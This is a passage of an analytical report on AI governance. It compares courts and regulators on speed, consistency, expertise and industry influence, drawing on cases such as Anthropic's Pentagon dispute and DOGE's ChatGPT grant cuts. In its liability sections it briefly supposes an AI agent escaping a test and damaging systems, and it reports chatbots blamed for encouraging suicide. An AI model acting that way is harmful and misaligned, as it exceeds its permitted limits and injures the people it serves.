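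Without standards, a company that makes hiring software has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and might pay for an expensive compliance system that it later has to rebuild. Large companies can more easily afford a wrong guess. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission first proposed linking the new dates to the readiness of the standards, with a final deadline. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates, which at least let companies plan.

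Opponents of the delay, including many consumer and digital rights groups, argued that companies had known about the duties since 2024 and that the Act never made those duties conditional on standards. A delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. Standards alone do not explain the delay, since The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

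The objectors' best argument is that the postponement gives companies 16 more months to sell hiring and credit software that may never have to meet the rules. High-risk systems that reach the market before the duties start are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Some delay was probably unavoidable once the standards were late, but the legislators could have narrowed this exemption when they moved the dates.

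### What the EU left to the courts

The AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier under national law, because fault and causation are difficult to prove when the evidence is inside the company's software. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach had influenced what the AI did.

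The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Many businesses had considered the directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for it in Parliament, said in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected AI liability, according to Uuk, and other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to close the gaps.

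The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It imposes strict liability and expressly covers AI systems, so claimants avoid the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. The directive excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

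The claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. Suppose a family in Lyon believes that a chatbot contributed to their son's death. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as its safety tests. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the family has shown a defect, the court must presume that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

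Another rule, probably the most important one for AI, applies when a case is so technically complex that the family would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link. The family then need only show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. National judges will have to decide what "excessive difficulty" means, and their standards may differ between countries until the Court of Justice rules on it.

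The postponement of the high-risk duties weakens one of these tools, the presumption about broken safety rules. A claimant injured by a high-risk system cannot rely on a breach of duties that do not yet apply, so the presumption will often be unavailable before December 2027. It is also unclear whether the Act's duties for model providers count as product safety rules. If judges decide that they do, a finding by the AI Office against OpenAI could help a family sue.

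The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim. A job applicant rejected by biased software would have to use national discrimination law. If an escaped AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company would need another legal basis for its claim.

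Manufacturers also keep some defences. Gori pointed out that a company can argue that a product left its control against its will, a rule that makes sense when a thief takes a car from a factory. An AI developer whose model escaped from a test might make the same argument. Gori asked whether it should be enough for the developer to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it had done to prevent it. The directive does not settle that question for AI, so the first judge to hear such a case will have to decide it.

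## Speed and consistency compared

Based on AI disputes so far, the first judge to hear a claim about an escaped AI agent will probably need years to decide it. The table below covers twelve questions from those disputes. A question became live when the product or practice reached the public or, if the trouble came later, when someone was first hurt or complained. A binding answer is a rule, order or ruling that at least one company had to obey, even if it could still appeal. Rulings that only let a case continue do not count. An answer reaches the merits if it settles the substance of the dispute rather than a point of procedure. Time is counted from calendar month to calendar month, and open questions are counted up to December 2026.

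| Question | Became live | First binding answer | Months | Did it reach the merits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could Ross use Westlaw headnotes to train a search tool? | May 2020, Thomson Reuters sues | February 2025, Delaware trial court | 57 | Yes |
| Can a US company train a chatbot on books? | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | June 2025, California trial court | 31 | Yes, for one company |
| Can a model contain song lyrics? (Germany) | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | November 2025, Munich court | 36 | Yes |
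| Can a chatbot reuse press articles in its answers? (EU) | June 2023, start of the disputed use | None | 42 so far | No |
| Can OpenAI use Italians' data to train ChatGPT? | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | March 2023, Garante's emergency order | 4 | Provisionally |
| Can Clearview collect Italians' faces? | January 2020, press exposure | February 2022, Garante's fine | 25 | Yes |
| Can Clearview sell searches to American businesses? | January 2020, press exposure | May 2022, ACLU settlement | 28 | No |
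| Is a company liable for a death blamed on its chatbot? | October 2024, Garcia sues | None | 26 so far | No |
| Does Workday's software discriminate? | June 2021, Mobley complains to the EEOC | None | 66 so far | No |
| Do Autopilot's controls keep drivers attentive? | May 2016, Joshua Brown's death | December 2023, recall | 91 | Partly, since Tesla filed the recall itself |
| Was Tesla at fault in the Key Largo crash? | April 2019, the crash | August 2025, jury verdict | 76 | Yes |
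| What must makers of general-purpose models do? (EU) | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | August 2025, AI Act duties begin | 33 | Yes, by legislation |

The row on Italians' data shows how the counting works. The count starts on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first decision that OpenAI had to obey was the Garante's emergency order of 30 March 2023, four months later. The last column has "provisionally" because the Garante had only taken a first look and thought that OpenAI seemed to have no legal basis for training. The wait for a final answer has been far longer. The Garante fined OpenAI 24 months after the release, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine at 40 months without deciding whether the training was lawful.

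Agencies gave both the fastest and the slowest answers in the table. Much of the 91 months before the Autopilot recall passed after NHTSA had closed its first investigation. When it opened another in 2021, it reached the recall in a little over two years. Agencies can choose when to look at a problem, whereas courts have to take the cases that plaintiffs bring. The four court rulings in the table that reached the merits took between 31 and 76 months. Some of that delay came from plaintiffs, who first sued over the Key Largo crash two years after it happened.

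Nonbinding guidance can come sooner than a binding ruling. The Copyright Office issued its guidance on AI-generated works two years before the appeals court ruled on the same point.

### How long rules and lawsuits usually take

Twelve disputes are too few to show what is normal, and people tend to hear about the hard ones, so the general figures are a useful check.

Working from limited information, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) that 16 rules had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Later figures are lower. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), the advocacy group Public Citizen found that rules with a large economic effect took about two and a half years after first appearing on the government's agenda of planned rules.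 The average was over four years if the agency began with an optional advance notice. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at 13 months.

These studies cover different rules and do not all measure the same thing, and a single rule that takes 14 years raises an average much more than a median. In all of them, the time taken depends heavily on the agency. Cato found that the median rule from the agency running Medicare took just over a year, while the workplace safety agency issued only four rules in the period, which took a decade on average. In a separate study, GAO found that agencies also took shortcuts, skipping the published proposal, and with it the usual chance to comment in advance, for about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010.

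In the federal courts, the median civil case ended 6.9 months after filing in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. This median includes cases that settle or fail early. For cases that went to trial, the median was 33.7 months.

The median for all cases had been 22.5 months a year earlier, about three times as long, because a mass litigation in one district had raised it. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* lists about 355,000 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025. One district in northern Florida accounted for 148,428 of them, with a median of almost four years. That district was handling a mass litigation over earplugs. CPR, a body that promotes settling disputes out of court, calls it the largest in history in *MDL Cases Soar*.

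The districts that hear most of the AI cases are slow to reach trial. The median time to trial was 36.9 months in San Francisco's district, 42.3 in Delaware and 51.7 in Manhattan. Only 32 of the 6,017 cases that ended in the San Francisco district that year did so at trial. *New York Times v. OpenAI* would reach trial in the spring of 2028 if it needed one and kept to the Manhattan median.

In the EU, preliminary rulings took 16.9 months on average in 2025, down from 17.2 the year before, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). The Court received the Hungarian judge's questions in *Like Company v. Google* in April 2025 and is expected to rule in the spring of 2027, about two years later.

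In the United States, an agency rule and a trial take about the same time, often two to four years, but only the rule then covers a whole industry.

### Whether delay favours AI companies

In *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (May 2026), Georgetown University law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that delay in the courts favors AI companies. Most big legal questions about AI are close, in Wilf-Townsend's view, so a judge could write a plausible opinion either way. While the judge waits for more evidence, companies build on the assumption that what they are doing is legal. By the time of the ruling, so much money depends on that assumption that few judges would want to rule against it.

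Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend an amount on AI infrastructure in 2026 that would rank 25th among national economies, between Sweden and Argentina. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled in the first three months of the year, to nearly $20 billion. Over roughly the same months, the *Times* litigation went from docket entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. Wilf-Townsend hopes that judges will find training to be fair use, so the criticism of the courts' pace is not an excuse from the losing side.

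*Bartz v. Anthropic* appears to fit the argument. Judge Alsup held Anthropic liable only for its library of pirated books, and Wilf-Townsend points out that this let him avoid finding that training itself was illegal. The company could pay $1.5 billion and carry on. But Alsup also gave ordinary legal reasons for approving the training, and readers can't tell from his opinion whether the money influenced him. Judge Chhabria, whose case involved the same industry, thought that training would often be illegal. He dismissed the idea that losing copyright cases would stop the technology, since companies that expected to earn billions from it could find a way to pay authors.

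*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is a weak counterexample. Ross, an AI company, lost twice, the second time four months after Wilf-Townsend wrote, but it had closed long before, so no investors or customers depended on the result. Still, the judges' main reasons, direct competition and needless copying, apply no less to a bigger company.

Judge Stein's ruling on OpenAI will be the real test, though even that may be hard to interpret, since a narrow ruling could come from caution or from the law. The odds may not favour AI companies as strongly as Wilf-Townsend believes. A judge who finds infringement can award money instead of shutting a model down. Delay has also given publishers time to sell training licences, and under the precedents of the federal appeals court in New York, a working licensing market is one of a copyright owner's best arguments.

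Wilf-Townsend adds that delay can also hold AI back. A hospital that does not know who will pay when a diagnostic tool makes a mistake may decide not to use the tool, and the longer the courts take, the longer patients go without it. This is plausible, though the article gives no figures on how many hospitals have done this. Wilf-Townsend concludes that nobody can predict who will benefit from slow courts.

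The proposed remedies include more rulemaking by agencies, clear safe harbours for companies, competent outside auditors and faster court procedures. Rulemaking is the least convincing remedy for delay because it takes so long. Judges could speed up court procedures without waiting for Congress, by ruling earlier on a less complete record.

### Asking a court to stop something

Courts can act very quickly when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, because the judge does not have to wait for discovery or make final findings of fact. The plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm in the meantime that the court cannot repair later, and that an order would be fair and in the public interest.

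Anthropic used this route against the US Defense Department. The company had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for hostile foreign actors and had never applied it to an American company, according to California Insider's *Pentagon Appeals After Judge Blocks Designation of Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude.

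Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, one of which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue twice. On 9 March 2026 it filed a complaint in San Francisco (TechNet, *Trade Associations Amicus Brief*, 2026) and petitioned the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026).

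The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case. She held a hearing on 24 March and granted the injunction two days later, 17 days after the complaint. In her order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found that the government had probably acted unlawfully by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond and by ignoring steps that Congress required, such as considering less intrusive measures. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that she delayed the order for seven days so that the government could appeal, which it did on 2 April.

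Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought the order did not touch the second designation, which would leave Anthropic about where it had been the day before the order. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, but they did not want to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to SupplyChainBrain. They agreed to speed up the case and set the hearing for 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

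Both courts reached the merits within seven months of the filing, and they disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it and had no real basis to fear sabotage. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that barred military contractors from any business with the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

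On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

Anthropic's case was easier to decide quickly than most AI disputes because the government's action was recent and the parties mainly argued about its legality and motives. The Cologne court that refused to stop Meta's training and the San Francisco judge who kept a ChatGPT account locked were in a similar position, since each had to rule on one act before it happened or continued. Authors whose books were used to train a model years ago can rarely claim such urgency, because money can usually make up for a lost licence fee.

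### Conflict between decision-makers

The two Anthropic rulings are an example of conflict, in which decision-makers give different answers at about the same time. The rulings applied different laws, so both can stand. But the judges disagreed about why the government had acted, and Katsas rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria are a purer example, because they applied the same law to similar facts and disagreed about market dilution. A company can plan for this kind of conflict, at some expense, by finding out which courts and regulators have authority over it and following the strictest. Some employers may have to do this now that federal courts in different regions disagree about whether job applicants can sue over age bias.

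American courts usually resolve conflicting rulings through appeals, but each appeal settles a question for only one region, and the parties in *Bartz* and *Garcia* reached settlements before an appeals court could review those cases. The Supreme Court could resolve the remaining disagreements on federal law, but Wilf-Townsend expects it to avoid AI cases unless the appeals courts split on something important or a ruling threatens the industry's finances.

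Consolidation, as in the 33 San Francisco suits against OpenAI, prevents trial judges from issuing conflicting rulings, but it cannot combine state cases with federal ones. It can also be slow, as it was in the earplug cases in northern Florida.

The EU's preliminary rulings can prevent a conflict instead of correcting it, but only if a national judge asks the Court of Justice for a ruling. The Munich court decided the song lyrics case without doing so. A request does not guarantee a ruling either. Of the 458 references the Court closed in 2025, 76 ended without one, according to its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The training questions in *Like Company* may also go unanswered.

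The one-stop shop serves a similar purpose among data protection authorities, but it makes everyone dependent on how quickly the lead authority acts. The four EU countries that fined Clearview did so separately, without the one-stop shop, and still agreed on the law. Applying the same regulation to the same conduct may have mattered more than having a single regulator.

### Reversal over time

Reversal means that the same decision-maker, or its successor, later changes the decision. It is harder to plan for than conflict because a company cannot comply with a rule that has not been made yet.

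Judges also change their positions, but when Judge Bibas changed his mind about fair use in *Ross*, he had to explain why in a published opinion, which the appeals court then reviewed. The EEOC could delete its guidance on hiring software without a comparable explanation or review. An employer that had built its checks around that guidance could not appeal the deletion, because guidance creates no rights.

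Several things make reversal slower. One panel of a federal appeals court normally cannot overrule an earlier one, so a company can rely on a precedent until the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Notice and comment slows the repeal of a final rule. *Loper Bright* also adds some stability, since a court that has settled the best reading of a statute will not replace it just because the agency's leaders have changed. *Trump v. Slaughter* tends to reduce stability by tying the agencies more closely to each president.

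Letting private people sue protects against reversal in a different way. Mobley's case, for example, went on after the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact.

Stability is a drawback when the first answer was wrong, and a court sometimes has to reverse an earlier ruling to end a conflict. The D.C. Circuit may soon face that choice. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, and thinks it will probably rehear Anthropic's. If the full court then rules for the company, it will end the conflict between the courts in Washington and San Francisco, but it will also undo a decision that defence contractors have had since September.

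## Technical knowledge and industry influence compared

A quick and consistent answer is of little use if the decision-maker misunderstands the technology or favours the companies that make it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), the standard analysis of when the law should rely on lawsuits and when on regulators, compares two ways of reducing accidents. Under liability, people who cause harm pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying makes them careful. Under regulation, the state tells people in advance which precautions to take. The paper's four conditions for choosing between them fit the AI cases fairly well.

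### Shavell's four conditions

Suppose a company spends an amount x on safety, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the total x + p(x)h, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that always pays for the harm it causes bears this same total, so it will choose the right level of care without an official having to work out what that level is. The four conditions concern what can prevent this result or make it too expensive.

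If companies know more about a risk than officials do, Shavell prefers liability, because a company that expects to pay damages will use its knowledge to find the cheapest way to reduce it. If an agency knows more, he thinks it should set rules. With Autopilot, Tesla had a record of every warning that George McGee ignored, but only NHTSA had compared Tesla's monitoring with that of other manufacturers. Liability is therefore suited to judging how Tesla treated a driver it knew to be careless, and regulation to deciding how good a monitoring system should be.

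The second condition is that the injurer can pay. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. With assets of only y, the company in the example minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. Suppose a $1 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The measure is well worth its cost because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. But a company with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so the measure cuts its expected liability by only $500,000, and the company has no financial reason to buy it.

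Character.AI comes close to this situation. The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, and one award like the one against Tesla would have been more than seven times that. But the company was worth far more when it designed the app, so its bankruptcy is better evidence that victims may go unpaid than that the company skimped on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that large firms can be judgment-proof too. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could still cause a disaster it cannot pay for.

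Shavell's third condition is whether the victim is likely to sue. Some victims never learn what harmed them, and others lose less than a lawsuit would cost. Employers, for example, seldom tell job applicants whether software rejected them. Derek Mobley had an unusual clue, a rejection that arrived in the middle of the night. Courts can partly correct for missing lawsuits by raising the damages. Damages equal to the harm divided by the chance that the company will have to pay restore its incentive to be careful, so they should be four times the harm if only one victim in four sues and wins. But nobody knows what fraction of biased rejections leads to a successful claim. This condition favours an agency, which can inspect software before anyone complains, although the EEOC has stopped pursuing the kind of claim that most of these applicants would have.

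The last condition is administrative cost. A liability system spends money only when someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay, compared with 85 per cent under the US vaccine injury compensation programme. In the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, each family must still prove what caused its own loss. California's companion chatbot law instead requires every operator to have a procedure for suicidal users, and such a rule is probably cheaper than separate lawsuits when millions of people use the same few products.

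Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents are best left mainly to liability, and that regulators should control many hazards to health and the environment. Advanced AI has features of both groups, since its developers know the most about it but may be unable to pay for the worst harm it could cause. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator that knows too little can set a modest minimum standard, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to exceed it.

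### How judges learn about a technology

An American judge hears mostly from experts whom the parties choose and pay. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets experts testify only if they have relevant expertise, sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have had to check this before the jury hears the expert. They may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it and how often it goes wrong. A December 2023 amendment clarified that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony probably meets these requirements.

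The check removes some bad science, but two experts can both pass it and still contradict each other, so it does not give the judge a neutral account of the subject. Rule 706 lets judges appoint independent experts, usually at the parties' expense in civil cases, but they rarely do. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, only about one federal trial judge in five had ever appointed one. Lawyers dislike losing control of the evidence, and judges worry that a jury will adopt the court-appointed expert's opinion. German civil courts appoint experts much more routinely.

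Judges can also ask for a tutorial, common in patent cases, in which the two sides explain the technology before arguing about the law. William Alsup, who later decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, ordered one on lidar, the laser sensors in self-driving cars, when Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017. Judges can also learn about the technology from amicus briefs, such as the 56 in the OpenAI copyright litigation, but nobody cross-examines the people who write them.

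All these methods depend on finding people who understand AI and are willing to testify. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that frontier developers know far more than courts, regulators and even academic specialists. Many of the best-qualified outsiders used to work for these companies, and some probably still own shares in them. Others test models for a living and need developers' permission to access them. An injured family may therefore obtain the company's documents but struggle to find anyone to explain them to a jury.

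Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes a "malfunction" rule that would reduce the need for experts. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, for example, the jury could find the developer negligent without expert evidence on what it should have done differently. Product liability law in many states already has a similar rule for goods that plainly fail. Ramakrishnan's rule would help in cases like *Raine v. OpenAI*, where a jury can read the conversations. It would do little for Mobley, because no single rejection looks like a malfunction and only statistics can reveal a biased pattern.

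### How agencies learn

An agency can hire specialists and keep them working on one subject. A judge who has spent months learning how a language model works may preside over a bank fraud trial next, whereas the NHTSA engineers who tested Autopilot can apply what they learned to the next car. This advantage depends on having enough staff, and the unit that evaluates models at the EU's AI Office has only a few dozen people.

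Agencies can also compare companies by demanding information from all of them, but the answers come from the companies under scrutiny. An official who doesn't know a test exists cannot easily ask for its results, and a company has little reason to mention it.

Public comments are a cheaper source of technical knowledge, but companies have more time and money to write detailed ones than most members of the public do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee, examined nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. Business comments may have contained better information, and most of the rules were obscure and drew less public attention than AI does.

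### Officials who trusted a chatbot

Judges and officials now use AI in their own work, and both have made serious mistakes with it. Two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out that the rulings contained invented quotations, allegations nobody had made and misstated outcomes of earlier cases, according to the R Street Institute. In October 2025 the judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in one case and an intern had used ChatGPT in the other. Neither draft went through the usual checks before release.

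The parties caught these errors quickly because they had read the rulings closely and knew the record. Errors are less likely to be caught when neither side has a good lawyer, or when the error is a plausible misunderstanding rather than a fake quotation. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, while Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas uses AI to summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings.

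The officials' mistakes affected far more people. In early 2025, two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut federal spending, had to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) at the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds research, museums and films. They pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". The answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

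Many of ChatGPT's answers made little sense. Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience. Its whole explanation for flagging a study of the plastics industry was "#DEI". It also flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

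On 7 May 2026 a federal court in Manhattan ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing ideas it disliked, and equal protection by singling out grants because they mentioned a race or sex. When the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any bias, the judge replied that the government could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT", since it had chosen the tool and DOGE had written the question and adopted the answers.

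*When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, reports that the judge found the employees had not defined DEI for the chatbot and did not know how it interpreted the term. The judge also found that they had not looked at the grant applications, and saw no case in which a person had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed and kept the grant.

DOGE did not rely on the endowment's specialists, who could have read the applications, so it would be unfair to treat the case as a typical example of agency expertise. It is better evidence that an agency's knowledge protects nobody if its political leaders can ignore it. The case also shows the value of discovery, which produced ChatGPT records that the government did not hand over at first and that contradicted what it had told the court. The judge needed no technical training to understand them, since the prompts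 and answers were in plain English.

Ascher accepts that agencies may use language models, which might be good at reviewing research or finding weaknesses in a draft rule, as long as an accountable official can check the output. That condition would rule out many of the most tempting uses, because agencies save the most time on tasks whose results nobody has time to check.

### How companies influence agencies

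The modern theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want. A few companies each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost falls on millions of people who each lose too little to organise. Companies may ask for regulation themselves, because it can keep new competitors out. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones.

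Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, think that scholars diagnose regulatory capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited, they ask for evidence that a policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the rules still help but less than they should. They describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies work to weaken rules instead of using them against competitors.

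AI companies try to influence policy. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI rules. The industry is also funding the other side of the debate. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to one such group, Public First Action. These sums are evidence of the industry's effort to influence policy, which is easier to measure than its success.

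Documents that Time magazine obtained in 2023 come closer to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. They show that OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. This resembled the change OpenAI wanted, but other large companies had asked for the same thing, there were good reasons to regulate uses separately from models, and Parliament added new duties for the models themselves. Weak capture is therefore possible but unproven. The evidence from the Code of Practice is similarly mixed. Companies had better access to the drafting than campaigners did, but the final text still required a lot of the companies.

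Companies can also influence an agency without lobbying, because its officials have to learn the subject from someone. If nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for a developer, used to work for one or hopes to, officials may absorb the industry's assumptions without anyone intending it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Ramakrishnan quotes, thinks academic computer science has always been subject to this kind of influence, because researchers need the approval of a community whose agenda the companies set. The same people advise the AI Office and testify in court, so moving a dispute between the two does not avoid the problem.

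### How companies influence precedent

Companies cannot privately lobby a federal judge, who holds office for life and must decide on a public record that both sides have seen, but they can affect which cases produce rulings. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter explained how by contrasting "one-shotters", who go to court once or rarely, with "repeat players", who go often. A repeat player has experienced lawyers and can risk losing some cases. It also cares about the rule that will govern its later cases, and is willing to give up money in one case to protect that rule.

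An injured person usually cares only about the result of their own case, so a company can offer a generous settlement when it expects a bad precedent and fight when the facts are on its side. Over time, appeals courts will hear more of the cases the company expected to win, and the law may move in its favour even if every judge is impartial.

Some AI cases fit this pattern. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* protected Alsup's ruling that training is fair use from review, although Anthropic probably settled mainly to avoid the risk of ruinous damages. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in a 2018 Autopilot crash in California. It then took the Key Largo case to a jury and lost, so repeat players can misjudge their chances too. After the *Garcia* settlement, Character Technologies could no longer appeal an unfavourable ruling,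 which other plaintiffs now use.

Galanter's distinction also applies to the plaintiffs. The New York Times, Getty Images and the music publishers own huge catalogues and care about future licence fees, so they too are litigating for a rule. Bereaved parents are one-shotters, but the law firms and advocacy groups that represent many of them are not. Galanter thought one-shotters could catch up by organising, and the coordinated ChatGPT suits are an example. But a lawyer with a dozen clients may have to choose between a good offer for one family and a precedent that would help the others, and professional rules require the lawyer to put each client's interests first.

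### Do cases make bad AI law?

In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) examined the 14 private suits over generative AI pending in American courts in October 2023. She regards such suits as regulation, so she wants policymakers to consider what kind of rules they tend to produce.

She sees several benefits in court cases. A judge deciding a real dispute can ask whether a company copied particular pages and what it did with them, without having to speculate about the future of art. A lawsuit can also turn private complaints into a public issue, as Sarah Silverman's suit against OpenAI did for authors. Legislators may then act on the issue even if the plaintiff loses.

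Litigation can also reveal facts that companies prefer to keep private, though not always. In the Georgia defamation case that OpenAI eventually won, the company first tried to move the suit from state to federal court. The federal judge ordered it to name every member of its corporate entities, because the court's jurisdiction depended on their citizenship. OpenAI chose to return to state court instead.

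The essay warns mainly that a judge may base a general rule on unusual facts. Getty Images, a photo agency, illustrated its complaint against the image-generator company Stability AI with a picture of two footballers with merged arms and unnaturally bent legs, overlaid with a blurred Getty watermark. The picture is memorable, but the distorted bodies have nothing to do with copyright, and the watermark matters mainly to a separate trademark claim. A judge who reacted to either might write a rule that later courts would apply to image generators that produce no such pictures.

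Solow-Niederman predicted that *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, then awaiting trial, would affect chatbot companies even though Ross's search tool was not generative. She was largely right, since some commentators applied the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling to AI training in general. The court limited its ruling, much as she advises courts to do when a technology is new, but narrow rulings help less if companies and their lawyers respond to news coverage rather than the rulings' actual limits.

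She was also concerned about who sues and where. Most of the early plaintiffs were established authors, artists or large companies, and nearly all the suits were in the federal court in San Francisco. Someone whose loss is hard to value in money, such as a person whose old forum posts are in a training set, has less reason to sue, and judges tend to dismiss privacy claims that don't show a concrete injury. The range of plaintiffs has since widened considerably to include grieving parents, rejected job applicants and several states. The location has changed less. The Workday case and the 33 ChatGPT suits are all in San Francisco courts.

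Solow-Niederman proposes more litigation. If more kinds of people could afford to sue, in more places, no single unusual case would dominate. She also wants courts and regulators to treat each other as partners. A lawsuit might reveal that a company never tested its training data for bias, and a legislature could then require such tests from everyone. Courts can also give injured people a remedy where regulators leave a gap.

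### Objections to combining the two

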